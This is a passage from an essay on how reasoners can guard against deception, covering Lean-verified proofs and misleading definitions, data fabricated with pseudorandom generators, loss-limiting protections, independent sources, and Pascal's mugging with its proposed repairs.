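A reader who relies on Lean doesn't need to trust the prover or find the argument convincing, so rhetoric like Velikovsky's would have no effect. But somebody must still check that the formal statement means what people think it means. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Lean checks the statements in the formal files but not whether they capture everything in the paper.

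A misleading definition can do as much harm as a false step in a proof. In Lean's arithmetic of counting numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so a valid proof can show that subtracting one number from another never gives less than zero. Someone who didn't know the convention would think this applied to ordinary subtraction, where it is false. An adversary could hide a similar convention in a long list of definitions. Still, reading the statement and its definitions usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof, and people can do it once for everyone.

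People can also wrongly reject a proof. Aaronson expected some to dismiss the VP ≠ VNP proofs because of harmless details, such as unused lines of code.

### What no test can establish

Most claims that matter to people come without such a proof. The test with the balls works because a true claim lets the prover do something that a false one doesn't. A lender has no comparable way to test a promise to repay a loan next year. A swindler can answer every question as an honest borrower would, until disappearing becomes profitable. Questions about motives also lack the precise definitions that Lean requires. A company can prove that its software meets a specification, but not that the specification includes everything its customers care about.

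Some false data would pass every practical test even if the question were precise. Suppose a lottery operator says that he draws a million bits, each 0 or 1, by tossing coins. In fact he tosses only 256 coins and feeds the results into a pseudorandom generator. He knows all the later draws in advance and can sell them to an accomplice. The argument that nobody can detect this from the published draws is short:

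1. By definition, no efficient test can reliably tell a secure generator's output from true coin tosses.
2. Suppose some efficient reasoner could usually tell this operator's draws from honest ones.
3. Her method would then be exactly such a test, so the generator would not be secure.

So she can't exist if the generator is secure. A reasoner with unlimited computing power could still catch the operator by trying all 2^256 possible starting points, much as an opponent with that power beats a matching-pennies player who has too few coin flips. The same argument applies to any data that a fabricator can simulate with random numbers, such as the measurements in an invented medical trial. If he also knows exactly how real measurements vary and uses true randomness, even a reasoner with unlimited computing power will find no evidence in the data that it was invented.

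The argument assumes that secure generators exist, which is true if and only if one-way functions exist. If P = NP, neither exists. Aaronson puts the probability that P ≠ NP at 96%, but the existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption. AI companies have recently found weaknesses in some real cryptographic systems. In a joint statement reported in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), US agencies said that these discoveries affect some cryptography in current use but pose no immediate and widespread threat. Breaking one system would expose a fabricator who relied on it, but he could switch to another.

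A lottery player can protect herself by changing the procedure. She and the operator could each choose a random number in secret, seal it in an envelope, and then open both envelopes and combine the numbers to make the draw. If the method of combining gives every draw an equal chance, the result is random as long as either of them chose at random. She can therefore ensure a fair draw by choosing her own number at random, even though she still can't tell whether he cheated in choosing his.

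### Limiting the damage

When people can't reduce how often they are deceived any further, they can still reduce how much they lose each time. The person in the earlier example has a d′ of 2, faces a 1% rate of deception and gains 1 from each honest offer. The table shows her best policy if she can cut her loss from a deception from 20 to 5, for instance by paying in a way that lets her recover most of the money.

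| Loss per deception | Deceptions missed | Honest offers refused | Average cost per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 42% | 3.6% | 0.12 |
| 5 | 69% | 0.6% | 0.04 |

With this protection, she should let herself be deceived more often, and she is much better off, although judged by her rate of deception alone she would seem to have become careless. The protection has to be out of the adversary's reach, because a refund promised by the swindler is no more reliable than his other promises.

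Small stakes, such as a small first order from a new supplier, work in the same way. But a patient swindler will deliver the small orders and then vanish with the payment for a large one, so the buyer also has to consider what the supplier would lose by vanishing. A supplier who makes a 10% profit on each order gains as much by stealing one payment as by filling ten orders of that size, so he has a reason to stay honest only if he expects more than nine further orders after this one.

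A third protection is to consult independent sources. Suppose each source wrongly approves 10% of deceptive claims and wrongly rejects 10% of honest ones, and the sources' mistakes are unrelated.

| Rule | Deceptive claims accepted | Honest claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ask one source | 10% | 10% |
| Require all three to approve | 0.1% | 27% |
| Follow the majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Following the majority reduces both errors, which a stricter threshold can't do. But the sources must be independent. If there is a 5% chance that the adversary controls all three, like the salesman who owns the inspectors, the buyer will accept at least 5% of deceptive claims under any of these rules. Adding more sources that he might control in the same way won't bring the rate below 5%.

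### A bare promise of enormous value

None of these precautions will protect a reasoner that will stake anything on a large enough promise. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers from outside the universe to kill an unimaginably large number of people. The threat is almost certainly empty, but a reasoner that multiplies probabilities by stakes may still have to pay, because the stranger can name a number large enough to outweigh any doubt.

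Yudkowsky was worried about reasoners that give simpler hypotheses higher probabilities. In the standard version, each extra bit in the shortest program that describes a hypothesis halves its probability. Large numbers can have very short descriptions. Changing a stake from 10^100 to 10^(10^100) takes five more characters, or about 40 bits, which lowers the probability to about a trillionth of what it was, while the stake grows by far more than a trillion times.

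*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue between Blaise Pascal and a mugger who has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay Pascal the next day with many times the money in his wallet. Pascal thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would keep a modest promise, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly replies that he finds the larger promise much harder to believe.

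The mugger then claims to have magic powers. He asks Pascal how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, "however extravagantly generous". Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days for the wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. The offer has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet. His mistake was to give promises of every size the same probability.

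Pascal can't justify refusing on the grounds that paying would attract more muggers, because even if they took everything he owns, his loss would be finite, and the first mugger could promise more. He is vulnerable because his utility is unbounded, meaning he sets no limit on how much a good outcome can be worth. Large stakes alone don't create the problem. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises the way people sometimes use the term for high stakes at any probability, when it should also require a very small one.

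One repair is to lower the probability as the claimed power grows, as with the letters promising a fortune. The economist Robin Hanson suggested something like this in a 2007 comment on Yudkowsky's post, which Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* cites. If one person decides the fate of a million others, only about one person in a million can be in that position. So if a stranger claims that five dollars from the listener will save N lives, the listener should divide the probability that this is true by about N, and the stranger gains nothing by naming a larger number.

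The penalty can be too strong. Suppose the stranger claims power over 10^100 lives and then makes the sky split open on request. The listener would still have to disbelieve him, because the chance that she is hallucinating is far greater than one in 10^100. Yudkowsky raised this objection himself in a later essay, *Pascal's Muggle*. The penalty also depends on counting people, but Bostrom's mugger promises all the happy days to one person, Pascal. To stop him, Pascal would have to count days of life instead, and another mugger might promise something harder to count.

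A simpler repair is to ignore any outcome with a probability below some cut-off, such as one in a million. This stops Bostrom's mugger, but an adversary can still exploit the reasoner by offering her a penny to accept a risk of death just below the cut-off. She ignores the risk and accepts. A million such bets would offer her $10,000 in total and carry a 63% risk of death. She could avoid this by adding up the risks before applying the cut-off, but she would then need a rule for which risks to add together.

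The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed that any repair will have some odd consequence. Suppose a person is certain to have a good life. She can trade this for a 99% chance of something vastly better, and then keep trading, where each trade cuts her remaining chance by 1% but offers something vastly better still. Each trade looks like an improvement, but after about 3,700 of them she has less than one chance in 10 quadrillion of getting anything. To avoid this, she must either refuse some trade, however large the gain, or say that the last option is no better than the first even though every step was an improvement.

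If Pascal's utility is bounded, he will refuse the mugger at some point. Suppose that no outcome can be worth more to him than a billion happy days. At one chance in 10 quadrillion, the mugger's promise is then worth at most a ten-millionth of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet. Oddly, the bound also means that he sees almost no difference between outcomes close to the limit. He wouldn't give up a single happy day for a one-in-a-million chance to make something already worth nearly a billion days last a thousand times longer.

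The bound works whatever story the mugger tells, and it doesn't require Pascal to disbelieve good evidence. To get the wallet, the mugger must now persuade him that the promise has at least one chance in a billion of coming true. A swindler with an ordinary story can easily do that, so Pascal still needs the other precautions. He might give up as much as 1,000 happy days for a promise that seems to have one chance in a million of coming true.
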